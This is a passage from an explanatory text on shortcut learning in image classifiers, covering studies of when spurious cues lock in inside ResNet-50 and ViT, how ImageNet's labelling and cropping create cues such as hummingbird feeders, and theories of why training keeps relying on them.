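Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how long a cue's influence stays in its original place in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They ran pairs of images that differed in one cue, such as the background behind a bird, through the same network. At one layer of the run with the cue, they replaced the numbers at the cue's position with those from the run without it, then let the network finish. They did this separately at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16.

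Their first measure, locality, is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original position. Let $h_l^+(u)$ be the list of numbers at place $u$ in layer $l$ with the cue present, $h_l^-(u)$ the list without it, and $M$ the places that the cue covers. Then

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u \in M} \lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u)\rVert}{\sum_{u} \lVert h_l^+(u) - h_l^-(u)\rVert},$$

where the bars stand for the overall size of a list of differences.

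The second measure, withdrawability, is how much of the cue's effect on the logit the replacement undoes. If the predicted label has a logit of $z^+$ with the cue, $z^-$ without it and $z_l$ after the replacement at layer $l$, then

$$W_l = \frac{z^+ - z_l}{z^+ - z^-}.$$

In the jacket example, suppose "neck brace" has a logit of 8 with the stiff collar and 2 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the logit to 2.6, withdrawability there is 5.4/6, or 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.4, withdrawability is 0.1. Wang and Lu say that a cue has "locked in" once withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

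The tests mainly used two collections of composite pictures. Waterbirds has birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. UrbanCars has cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds next to a second object. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last.

| Pictures | Network | Locality fell before lock-in | Cue locked in | Median depth of lock-in (middle half of cases) |
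|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

In most cases, the cue's effects spread to other places before a replacement at the original position stopped undoing them. The percentages for this order exclude cases where one or both changes did not happen. Lock-in, the point at which the replacement stopped working, came slightly earlier in the transformer, which fits with its tokens being able to exchange information across the whole picture from the first block.

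When the paper's subtitle refers to classifiers that keep using cues after their removal, it means removal partway through the network. Removing the cue from the photograph eliminates all of its effect by definition, because that is what $z^-$ measures.

For ResNet-50, the averaging formula shows that withdrawability at the last grid is the share of the cue's effect on the logit that comes through the cue's own cells. A value of 0.2 would mean that 80% of the collar's effect came through other cells, such as those over the face. In ViT-B/16, some loss of control is inevitable because the final layer reads only the class token, which Wang and Lu never replace. This cannot explain most of their result, however, because lock-in usually began little more than halfway through the network.

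Lock-in also occurred at a greater depth when the researchers replaced a wider area around the cue, but it still occurred. Replacing random areas of the same size did not produce this pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes from the cue and not from the replacement itself.

Wang and Lu used these measurements to design a correction called Evidence Reset. It picks the layer that maximises $(1 - L_l)W_l$, aiming for one where the cue has begun to spread but has not yet locked in. A small network then fills in the numbers at the cue's position using the numbers around it. Training uses pairs of images with and without the cue, but afterwards the method needs only the photograph and a mask showing where the cue is.

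Averaged over the two networks, the method raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the hardest combination of label and cue (such as waterbirds on land), from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Always correcting at the best single layer gave 91.4% and 73.9%, so most of the gain comes from correcting inside the network, and a smaller part from choosing the layer for each picture. Timing still mattered for pictures where the cue locked in, with the best correction before that point beating the best one after it by 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points.

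The method depends on an accurate mask. In a separate test on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.7% when the mask missed 40% of the cue. Correcting one cue can also leave another in place. On UrbanCars, correcting only the background slightly increased the influence of the second object.

Composite pictures make these experiments possible because researchers know exactly where the cue is and can produce a copy without it. But these pictures differ greatly from a photograph of a jacket. In Waterbirds, the cue is the entire background, so those results provide little evidence about small regions. UrbanCars includes a small cue, the second object, but the table combines it with the background. Wang and Lu report that in 6.3% of all cases, the cue locked in before any layer was usable for a correction, and that this was more likely with small cues than with others.

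The networks were also trained on pictures where each cue matched the label 95% of the time, and the analysis included only pictures where removing the cue lowered the logit by at least 0.5. The percentages in the table therefore describe cues that had a clear effect. Every test picture contained a bird or a car, so the experiments measured how a cue affects the choice between labels for an object that is present. They did not test how a cue produces a label for an object that is absent.

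## How labelled web photos tie a cue to a label

Researchers deliberately matched cues to labels in the composite pictures of birds and cars. In ImageNet, feeders became paired with hummingbirds unintentionally, through the way the ImageNet team named the labels, searched the web for photographs and checked the results. Cropping the photographs during training can then strengthen the pairing.

### Names, searches and checks

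The label names come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and gives each group a short definition. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to collect 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 groups of nouns. ImageNet-1k began as the dataset for a yearly competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers drew the first 1,000 labels at random from those available in 2010 and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 labels with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and the list has not changed since.

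The photographs sometimes fit the search words better than they fit WordNet's definitions. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the photographs under that label show sunglasses. "Tiger cat" means a striped domestic cat, but when they ran a model trained on captioned web images, it labelled 24% of the "tiger cat" training photographs as tigers. They consider this a fair estimate of the true share.

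The ImageNet team entered each label's synonyms into several search engines. They sometimes added the name of a broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and they repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr as sources and gives an average of more than 10,000 candidate photographs per label. The searches relied on the descriptions and categories attached to the photographs, so a portrait of a doctor could become a candidate for "stethoscope" because of its caption, before anyone had checked what it showed.

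Searches can also return many photographs of the same object. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs for each label. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training photographs are more varied, but the building appears many times there too, so a classifier could learn to treat its surroundings as evidence for the label.

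Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image searches at around 10%, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the photographs the searches returned. Each worker saw a set of photographs with the label's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the ones containing the object. Deng and colleagues wanted varied pictures, so they encouraged workers to accept photographs regardless of clutter or the number of objects shown. Several workers voted on each photograph, and harder labels needed more votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a photograph showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat.

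This check left few wrong labels. Russakovsky and colleagues found five in 1,500 of the competition's test photographs, an accuracy of 99.7%. But a photograph passes the check if the object is anywhere in it. A doctor's portrait is a correct "stethoscope" photograph even if the coat takes up twenty times as much of the picture as the instrument.

The workers' check also removed photographs that could have weakened the cues. A search for "hummingbird" presumably returned some feeders with no bird, which the workers were supposed to reject. A network trained on those photographs under another label would have learned that a feeder alone is not enough to label a photo "hummingbird", but the classification set has no label for "feeder without a hummingbird". The organisers later used some rejected photographs as negative examples, but only for a separate task in which programs had to find and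 outline every object.

### One label for a crowded picture

Kisel and colleagues describe a photo labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other labels, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. Because the photo has only one label, training on it raises the score for "computer mouse" and lowers the score for "printer", even though both objects are in the photo.

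In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured how often ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one label. They took 10,000 validation photographs, ten for each label, and collected possible labels for each photograph from the top five guesses of ten networks. Workers narrowed these to a few plausible labels. Other workers then gave each distinct object one label and chose the main object. Of the 10,000 photographs, 2,156 showed objects from at least two labels. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one the official label named.

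Networks still predicted the official label for those 650 photographs much more often than they would have by picking one of the visible objects at random, so they must have been using something that people did not consider important. Tsipras and colleagues discuss the label "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. The soldier wearing it is usually also in uniform, and "military uniform" is another label. Workers tended to choose the uniform as the main object, while networks predicted "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned that uniforms often appear in "pickelhaube" photographs, while pickelhaubes seldom appear in "military uniform" photographs. The researchers did not remove the helmets to test this. If they are right, clothing can count as evidence for something worn with it, much as in the example of the jacket and the neck brace.

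In 2011 the competition's organisers added a task in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Russakovsky and colleagues say the purpose was to test whether programs learned what the object looked like and not just its context. The standard classification score does not require a box.

For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven people to relabel all 50,000 validation photographs and draw boxes around the objects. They found no listed object in 3.8% of the photographs and objects from more than one label in 33.3%, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier recounts. Much of the difference comes from the labelling rules, since the annotators at first marked every object they could find, and later only those that stood out at first glance.

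They also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 0.3% in the organisers' check. The organisers had divided one collection at random into the validation and test sets, so the photographs can't explain the difference. The wording of the question probably explains much of it. When Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to confirm one label at a time, as in the original task, the workers approved some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs. Someone shown a kayak and asked whether it is a canoe may well say yes. According to Kisel and colleagues, every photograph labelled "canoe" in the validation set shows a kayak.

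The same group had already relabelled the photographs for 625 labels, leaving out most of the wild animals that only experts can tell apart. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, report that 37.9% of those photographs had several labels and 4.3% had none. The first figure may be higher there because household objects and clothes appear together more often than wild animals do.

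Networks trained on ImageNet seem to learn some of its mistakes. When Volkov and colleagues scored models against corrected labels instead of the old ones, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a network trained to predict ImageNet labels, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%. On photographs with one correct label that differed from the official one, EVA-02 was right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. EVA-02 was far more accurate than GPT-5.4 on photographs whose official label was correct, so general weakness does not explain its lower score here. It probably matched many of the wrong labels because its training photographs had the same kinds of labelling error.

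The annotators who corrected the labels saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them, and they relabelled only the validation photographs. The shares may differ in the training set, where many of the "canoe" photographs do show canoes.

Sometimes the annotators could not choose a label without relying on the surroundings. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of a white, creamy substance on someone's skin. They took it for body paint in one because the background seemed to show a festival and the person had stripes on their face, and for sunscreen in the other because the woman was on a beach in a bikini and a sun hat. They admit that either label could fit both photographs. A beach is an incidental cue for a label like "sunscreen", but it may also be the best evidence available.

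### People in photographs of other things

People are the most obvious example of something that appears in the photographs without its own label. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a face detector on ImageNet-1k and then paid workers to correct its results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 photographs, or 17% of the dataset. Only three of the 1,000 labels ("scuba diver", "groom" and "baseball player") name people. Faces appear in 59% of the photographs for clothing labels, 48% for musical instruments and under 2% for birds.

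In *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) estimated the age and gender of the people in the training photographs. The labels with the highest share of men included "tench" (92% of the faces), "Windsor tie" (93%) and "bulletproof vest" (89%). Those with the highest share of women included "brassiere" (89%) and "golden retriever" (88%). People seem to be in these photographs because they caught the fish, wore the clothes or owned the dog. The searches returned pictures that people had taken of their own lives, and no step in the collection process removed the people.

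The exact percentages are less certain because a network assigned the genders, and on a separate test it was right for only 69% of darker-skinned women. Dulhanty and Wong also measured shares of faces, not photographs, so 92% for "tench" does not mean that 92% of its photographs show a man.

In photos, people are hardest to separate from the objects they wear. A photo of a mask in use has to show at least part of a face. A neck brace usually has a chin above it and clothes below it, and a stethoscope hangs over the doctor's clothes. A shot wide enough to include the whole object also shows more of the person.

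Yang and colleagues measured this overlap using the boxes around objects and faces. Faces covered 25% of the object's area for "mask" and 31% for "snorkel". They trained and tested 15 networks on photographs with all the faces blurred. Top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points over all labels, but by 8.7 points for "mask" and 6.0 for "snorkel". The drop for "mask" would be expected if the networks used faces to recognise masks, but blurring a face also blurs the mask on it, so the experiment can't show which loss lowered the accuracy.

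A face alone is weak evidence for any particular label. Yang and colleagues counted about 1,430 photographs per label. Even if every photograph for "oxygen mask" showed a face, they would make up only about 0.6% of all the photographs with faces. That is six times the share expected by chance, but 106 labels have faces in more than half of their photographs, and a face would raise their odds similarly. To favour "neck brace" strongly, a network would need a rarer combination, such as a chin with a pale, upright band directly below it, which a stiff collar could provide.

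### Crops that lose the object

Training programs rarely use the whole photograph. On each pass through the collection, the standard program takes a random rectangle from each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, resizes it to the network's input size and keeps the original label. The network therefore gets a different picture each time, which helps it recognise objects at different sizes and positions. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, call this step indispensable for reasonable accuracy.

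A random crop can miss the labelled object. Yun and colleagues took 100 random crops from each of the 50,000 validation photographs and found that 8% of the crops did not overlap with a box around a labelled object at all. If the crop from a doctor's portrait contains only the coat, the program still labels it "stethoscope" and adjusts the weights to raise the "stethoscope" score for a picture of a coat.

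They also found that only 23.5% of the crops had an overlap score above 50%, but a crop can score lower and still show the whole object. The score is the area the crop and the object's box share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a bird's box fills a fifth of a photograph, a crop of the whole photograph scores only 20%.

The 8% figure is probably too low for stethoscopes. A box is the smallest rectangle that contains all the visible parts of the object, so when a tube hangs in a loop, the box also includes a lot of the coat. A crop from inside the loop overlaps the box but shows only cloth.

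Yang and colleagues trained their networks for 90 passes through the training set, so a label with 1,300 photographs would produce 117,000 crops. If the training photographs are like the validation ones, about 8% of those crops, or roughly 9,400, would not contain the object.

Training does not simply average these examples away. Yun and colleagues consider a picture that appears equally often under two labels. The average penalty is lowest when the network gives each label a softmax value of 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any number of labels. If a share $q_k$ of the pictures that look alike to the network have label $k$, the average penalty is

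$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k,$$

and it is lowest when $p_k = q_k$ for every label. Training therefore pushes the softmax value of a label towards the share of similar-looking training pictures that had that label.

Suppose training produces 1,000 crops that show a white coat and nothing else. If 300 come from "stethoscope" photographs and 700 are spread evenly over 70 other labels, the best softmax value is 0.30 for "stethoscope" and 0.01 for each of the others. "Stethoscope" is then the top prediction by a wide margin, although 70% of the crops had a different label and none showed a stethoscope.

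Yun and colleagues tested whether better labels for the crops would help. They used a stronger network to label each part of a photograph, then trained a ResNet-50 with the labels for the part inside each crop. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9%. When they instead used a single label from the stronger network for the whole photograph, accuracy stayed at 77.5%, so the gain did not come just from a better source of labels. It came partly from allowing several labels per crop, however, and ordinary accuracy doesn't measure how often a coat gets the label "stethoscope".

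### What a feeder is worth as evidence

How strongly a cue favours a label depends on how often it appears with that label and how often it appears with the others. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and part of a feeder in another 15%. For a label with 1,300 photographs, that is 390 showing at least part of a feeder.

Now suppose that feeders also appear in 0.03% (an invented figure) of the photographs for the other 999 labels. Those labels have about 1.3 million photographs between them, so about 390 would contain a feeder. Someone who guessed "hummingbird" knowing only that a training photograph contained a feeder would be right about half the time.

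The same calculation can be done with odds. Before anything is known about a photograph, the odds that its label is "hummingbird" are 1 to 999. A feeder is 1,000 times as common in hummingbird photographs as in the others, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 1,000:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.30}{0.0003} = \frac{1000}{999} \approx 1.$$

Odds of one to one are a probability of 50%. That would usually be enough to make "hummingbird" the top label, because the remaining 50% would be divided among all the other labels whose photos include feeders.

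The real collection may be more one-sided than this. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, hummingbird feeders appear in the training set only in photographs labelled "hummingbird". If so, nothing in the training data would keep the softmax value down at 50%. Their network's high confidence on photographs of empty feeders is consistent with this, though they chose those photographs because classifiers mislabelled them.

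Cropping can also separate the feeder from the bird. About 195 of the 1,300 photographs show a whole feeder, and over 90 passes they would produce about 17,500 crops. If 8% of these missed the bird, about 1,400 crops would not show it. Some of those would still show the feeder, and all would be labelled "hummingbird".

The odds that a picture with a feeder also shows a hummingbird can be very different where people use the classifier. Suppose one garden picture in a thousand shows a hummingbird, as in the training set, and 30% of those pictures still show a feeder, but so do 3% of the pictures without a hummingbird. In 100,000 such pictures, about 30 would show a feeder and a hummingbird, and about 3,000 would show a feeder alone, so the probability of a hummingbird given a feeder is about 1%. A network with the training odds built into its weights would still give "hummingbird" a probability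 of about 50% for a picture with a feeder.

A collar should be a weaker cue for "neck brace" than a feeder is for "hummingbird". Yang and colleagues count 49 clothing labels in ImageNet-1k, and the photographs with those labels must include many collars without a brace. If stiff collars appeared in 30% of the "neck brace" photographs and 3% of the others (again invented figures), a stiff collar would raise the probability of "neck brace" only to about 1%. The collar in the jacket photograph would probably also have to look like a brace for the photograph to get that label.

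## Why training keeps the cue even when the object is visible

Hummingbird feeders rarely appear in photographs with other labels, so they are good evidence for "hummingbird". Most hummingbird photographs also show the bird, and a network that recognised the bird would not need the feeder. But training tends to keep the network relying on the feeder, partly because of the rule that updates the network's weights.

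### One training step

The penalty $-\ln p$ is known as the cross-entropy loss. For a photograph $x$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes each final-layer weight by

$$\Delta w_{kj} = \eta\,\bigl(y_k - p_k(x)\bigr)\,\phi_j(x),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. For the correct label the bracket is positive, so the weight of every active entry goes up. Suppose a network gives "stethoscope" a softmax value of 0.1 for a doctor's portrait, and the entries for tubing and for a white coat both have a value of 2. Both weights then rise by $1.8\eta$. The formula makes no distinction between entries that respond to the object and entries that respond to something near it.

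The bracket also shrinks as the network improves. Once the network assigns 0.99 to "stethoscope", the same portrait raises the two weights by only $0.02\eta$. If the coat brought the value up to 0.99, the portrait does little more to strengthen the weight on the tubing.

### Two weights, worked through

In a simple example, a classifier chooses between two equally common labels, "neck brace" and "no brace", using two features that each take the value +1 or −1. The core feature $x_c$ comes from a poor detector for the brace itself and matches the label in 80% of the training photographs. The cue $x_s$ is the neckline of a hospital gown and matches the label in 95%. The classifier computes $f = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and gives "neck brace" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-f})$, the two-label form of softmax.

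Both weights start at zero, so every photograph starts at 50%. The average first push on a weight is half the gap between the share of photographs in which its feature is right and the share in which it is wrong. That is 0.45 for the neckline and 0.30 for the brace, so the weight of the cue grows faster from the start. If the two features make their errors independently, training ends with

$$w_s = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad w_c = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39.$$

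| Brace detector | Gown neckline | Probability of "neck brace" |
|---|---|---|
| positive | present | 99% |
| negative | present | 83% |
| positive | absent | 17% |
| negative | absent | 1% |

The neckline points to the wrong label in 5% of the training photographs. The classifier gets all of these wrong, even though the brace detector is right in four out of five. The classifier's overall accuracy is still 95%, and no other pair of weights would do better. It would assign 83% to "neck brace" for a jacket whose edge looked like the neckline of a gown.

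Relying on the neckline makes sense here, because it is better evidence for the label than such a poor detector. It is harder to explain why networks rely on cues when the object is clear enough to determine the label in every photograph.

### Simple cues and starved features

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures but fails on others. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes moved. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location both fitted the training pictures, so the pictures could not show which one the researchers wanted.

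In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) propose that a network learns the simplest rule, which the idea of a shortcut does not by itself predict. They count a feature as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the labels. In one test, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. GoogLeNet could learn the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. But four networks trained on the combined pictures all relied only on the digits, and swapping the photographs at random left their scores almost unchanged.

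Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which a simple feature could predict the label at most 95% of the time, while each of several complex features always predicted it. Small networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing, but when it was present they used only that feature and stayed at about 95%. Unlike the neckline, this cue was worse evidence than the alternatives, and relying on it lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a core feature that depends on whether two values agree. Enough data to learn this feature by itself is no longer enough when a simpler cue is also available.

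*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) uses the shrinking bracket in the training step to explain how a cue learned early can hold back other features. Once the model can classify most photographs correctly from the cue, those photographs change it only slightly, too little for the remaining features to develop. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

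One of their experiments used handwritten digits in two colours. The network scored 91.1% in training but only 23.7% on a test that mostly reversed the link between colour and label. This is weak evidence for starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour matched it in 80% or 90% of the training pictures.

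Their test on celebrity photographs is more convincing because the label was hair colour, which is visible in the picture. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. A ResNet-50 was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, its worst group. Adding a penalty for large logits raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. Starvation predicts an improvement because the penalty stops the cue from producing very confident answers early on, but other theories predict one too.

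### When the core feature is perfect

Suppose now that the brace detector is right in every training photograph. The first pushes are 0.50 for the brace and 0.45 for the neckline, so the cue still gets nearly as much weight at first. Later, the weight of the brace keeps growing, while that of the neckline levels off where the photographs that support it and those that contradict it cancel out:

$$0.95\,e^{-w_s} = 0.05\,e^{w_s}, \qquad w_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19 \approx 1.47.$$

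The classifier now labels every training photograph correctly, but it still uses the cue. If the brace detector outputs 0 for a new picture, meaning no evidence either way, the classifier gives "neck brace" a probability of 81% from the neckline alone.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this effect a statistical skew. They proved that in simple classifiers the cue's influence relative to the core feature can shrink as slowly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving that influence can require squaring the training time. To test the effect in neural networks, they started with equal numbers of pictures in which an added cue matched the label and pictures in which it didn't. They then duplicated the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no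 new information about the objects, but networks trained on them relied more on the cue.

They also describe a geometric skew, which concerns the size of the weights. Given enough time, a simple classifier trained this way approaches the "max-margin" solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Separating a large collection by the objects alone takes larger weights than separating a small one, perhaps because a large collection has more examples that are hard to separate. The classifier can therefore have smaller weights overall if it uses the cue for most examples and the objects only for the exceptions, where the cue points to the wrong label.

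In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them, on artificial data. The data had a core feature that was always right, a cue that was right 90% of the time but had values ten times as large, and 298 random numbers. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right but scored under 40% on a test where the cue was wrong 90% of the time.

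The core feature needs a weight of 1 to contribute 1 to the score, while the cue needs only 0.1. Max-margin training keeps the sum of squared weights small, so it favours the cue, whose squared weight is 0.01 rather than 1. The cue points to the wrong label in the exceptions, but the classifier can fit those by memorising their random numbers. Puli and colleagues proved that a large enough cue will outweigh a perfect core feature in such data if there are few exceptions and enough random numbers.

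They also explain the logit penalty differently from Pezeshki and colleagues. They say it works because it pushes all examples towards the same score for the correct label. The cue can't do this because it raises that score in some examples and lowers it in others. Both explanations account for the penalty's success, so that success doesn't show which one is right.

A classifier may rely on a cue in a photograph because it covers more pixels. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if that colour was the less reliable guide. This helps explain reliance on backgrounds better than reliance on a small cue such as a collar, which would need some other advantage, such as an easily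 detected sharp edge.

### Where the explanations disagree

In all these accounts, training does little to remove a cue once the network labels the training photographs correctly. The accounts differ on whether the network has learned to recognise the object by then. The strong forms of simplicity bias and gradient starvation imply that it hasn't. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this on stacked pictures similar to those of Shah and colleagues. Even when a network scored 0% on its worst group of pictures, a simple classifier could recover the core feature from the network's internal numbers.

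*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found much the same across a range of problems. Special training methods improved results mainly by weighting the features better in the final layer, not by producing better features. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' results, because a network can detect a truck and still give it almost no weight in the final layer. However, according to *Freeze then Train* (2022), a network learns the core feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the cue. The poor brace detector does not meet this condition, because it is wrong in 20% of photographs, compared with 5% for the neckline.

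Puli and colleagues point out that simplicity also can't explain why the classifier in their example favours one linear feature over another. Hermann and colleagues, however, found that linear models had little bias towards the more available feature. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' data contained no random numbers that a classifier could use to memorise the exceptions.

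Accounts differ on whether more training data helps. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections. With two labels, correcting a rule that is right 95% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. If a perfect rule took 10,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it would give the shorter total description only after about 35,000 photographs. The duplication experiment suggests that the additional photographs must include new exceptions, since more copies of the usual case made the classifier rely more on the cue.

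*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that computing each training step from a small random batch, as image training normally does, favours core features, while computing it from the whole training set favours shortcuts. The paper assumes that different parts of a network specialise in different features. Its prediction doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' small networks, which still relied on the simple feature after a search over batch sizes and other training settings.

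Much of this evidence comes from artificial pictures, which Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for images where texture matters most. Networks favored a few coarse patterns over many fine details that predicted the label better.

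### Texture, edges and whole shapes

For several years, many researchers thought that networks relied mainly on texture, such as fur or the weave of a cloth, to classify photographs. A 2019 experiment led by Robert Geirhos popularized this idea using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. Given a cat with the skin of an elephant, standard networks tended to choose "elephant", while people tended to choose "cat". On this view, the cloth of a jacket should affect the label more than the edge of its collar.

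Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in the experiment. The image-generating program applied the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the image than the shape did. The texture also contained pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

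Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from photographs of 16 kinds of object. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
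| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost little accuracy when the image was shuffled in nine tiles, which destroys an object's overall outline but leaves many of its parts whole. It lost most of its accuracy with 36 tiles, which break up the parts too. The model therefore seems to depend more on the shapes of parts than on texture or the whole outline. The comparison isn't exact, because the smoothing only about halved the fine detail and shuffling creates false edges between tiles.

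Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the 2019 test and parts of Burgert and colleagues' method, but they reach a similar conclusion about ResNet-50. They made new pictures that showed either a clear shape or a clear texture. The network's preference for texture on these was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the 2019 test. A collar edge is therefore a believable cue for "neck brace", since a network can respond to the shape of a part without seeing the whole brace's outline.

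### When context is good evidence

Surroundings help to identify objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the objects from ImageNet photographs and used a program to fill the gaps. Six networks still labeled 13.3% of the pictures correctly on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. When the researchers put the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the odd look of a cut-out object, but a network that ignored context would probably score worse on ordinary photographs.

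The same reliance causes errors when the surroundings change. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that networks can mislabel an object when its background belongs to another class. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from classes less and less related to the object. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones, and it declined for all 35 networks they tested. A minority of backgrounds had the opposite effect, and these more often showed human surroundings than nature.

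People react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but missing context affects their answers much less than a network's. A clear view of the object can outweigh the context. In the worked example, the neckline favours a brace by 19 to 1. If a clear view of a bare neck counted 1,000 to 1 against (an invented figure), the combined odds would still be about 53 to 1 against a brace. Relying on context is reasonable under these conditions if the cue accompanies the object about as often in use as in training.

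The defence fails for the photos of empty feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues collected, because they contain no blurred or half-hidden bird for the feeder to help identify. A feeder makes a hummingbird more likely, but seeing no bird there should make one much less likely. A network has little chance to learn this in training, since few if any training photos show a feeder under another label.

When a photo shows a feeder but no hummingbird, the missing bird may not lower the "hummingbird" logit. The entries in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer are never negative, so an entry that responds to hummingbirds is near zero when there is no bird. It then adds almost nothing to the logit, but it doesn't cancel what the feeder has added.

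## How common the problem is in ImageNet classifiers

A hummingbird feeder is a cue for only one of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 labels. Two research groups have searched all the labels for similar cues by having people inspect what a network's internal features respond to. One found spurious features for 357 labels and the other for 230. These counts show how many labels are at risk, but not how often a classifier mislabels a photo because of a cue. Other researchers have tried to estimate how often this happens by sorting classifiers' errors by cause.

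### Judging features one at a time

Singla and Feizi started with 232 labels, which they picked by combining the labels that several networks recognised best with those they recognised worst. Their network was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes. Its 2,048 entries are too many for people to check for every label, so the researchers ranked them by importance. For label $k$ and entry $j$, the importance is

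$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j,$$

where $\bar\phi_j$ is the average value of the entry over the training photographs that the network gives label $k$. This is the entry's average contribution to the label's logit.

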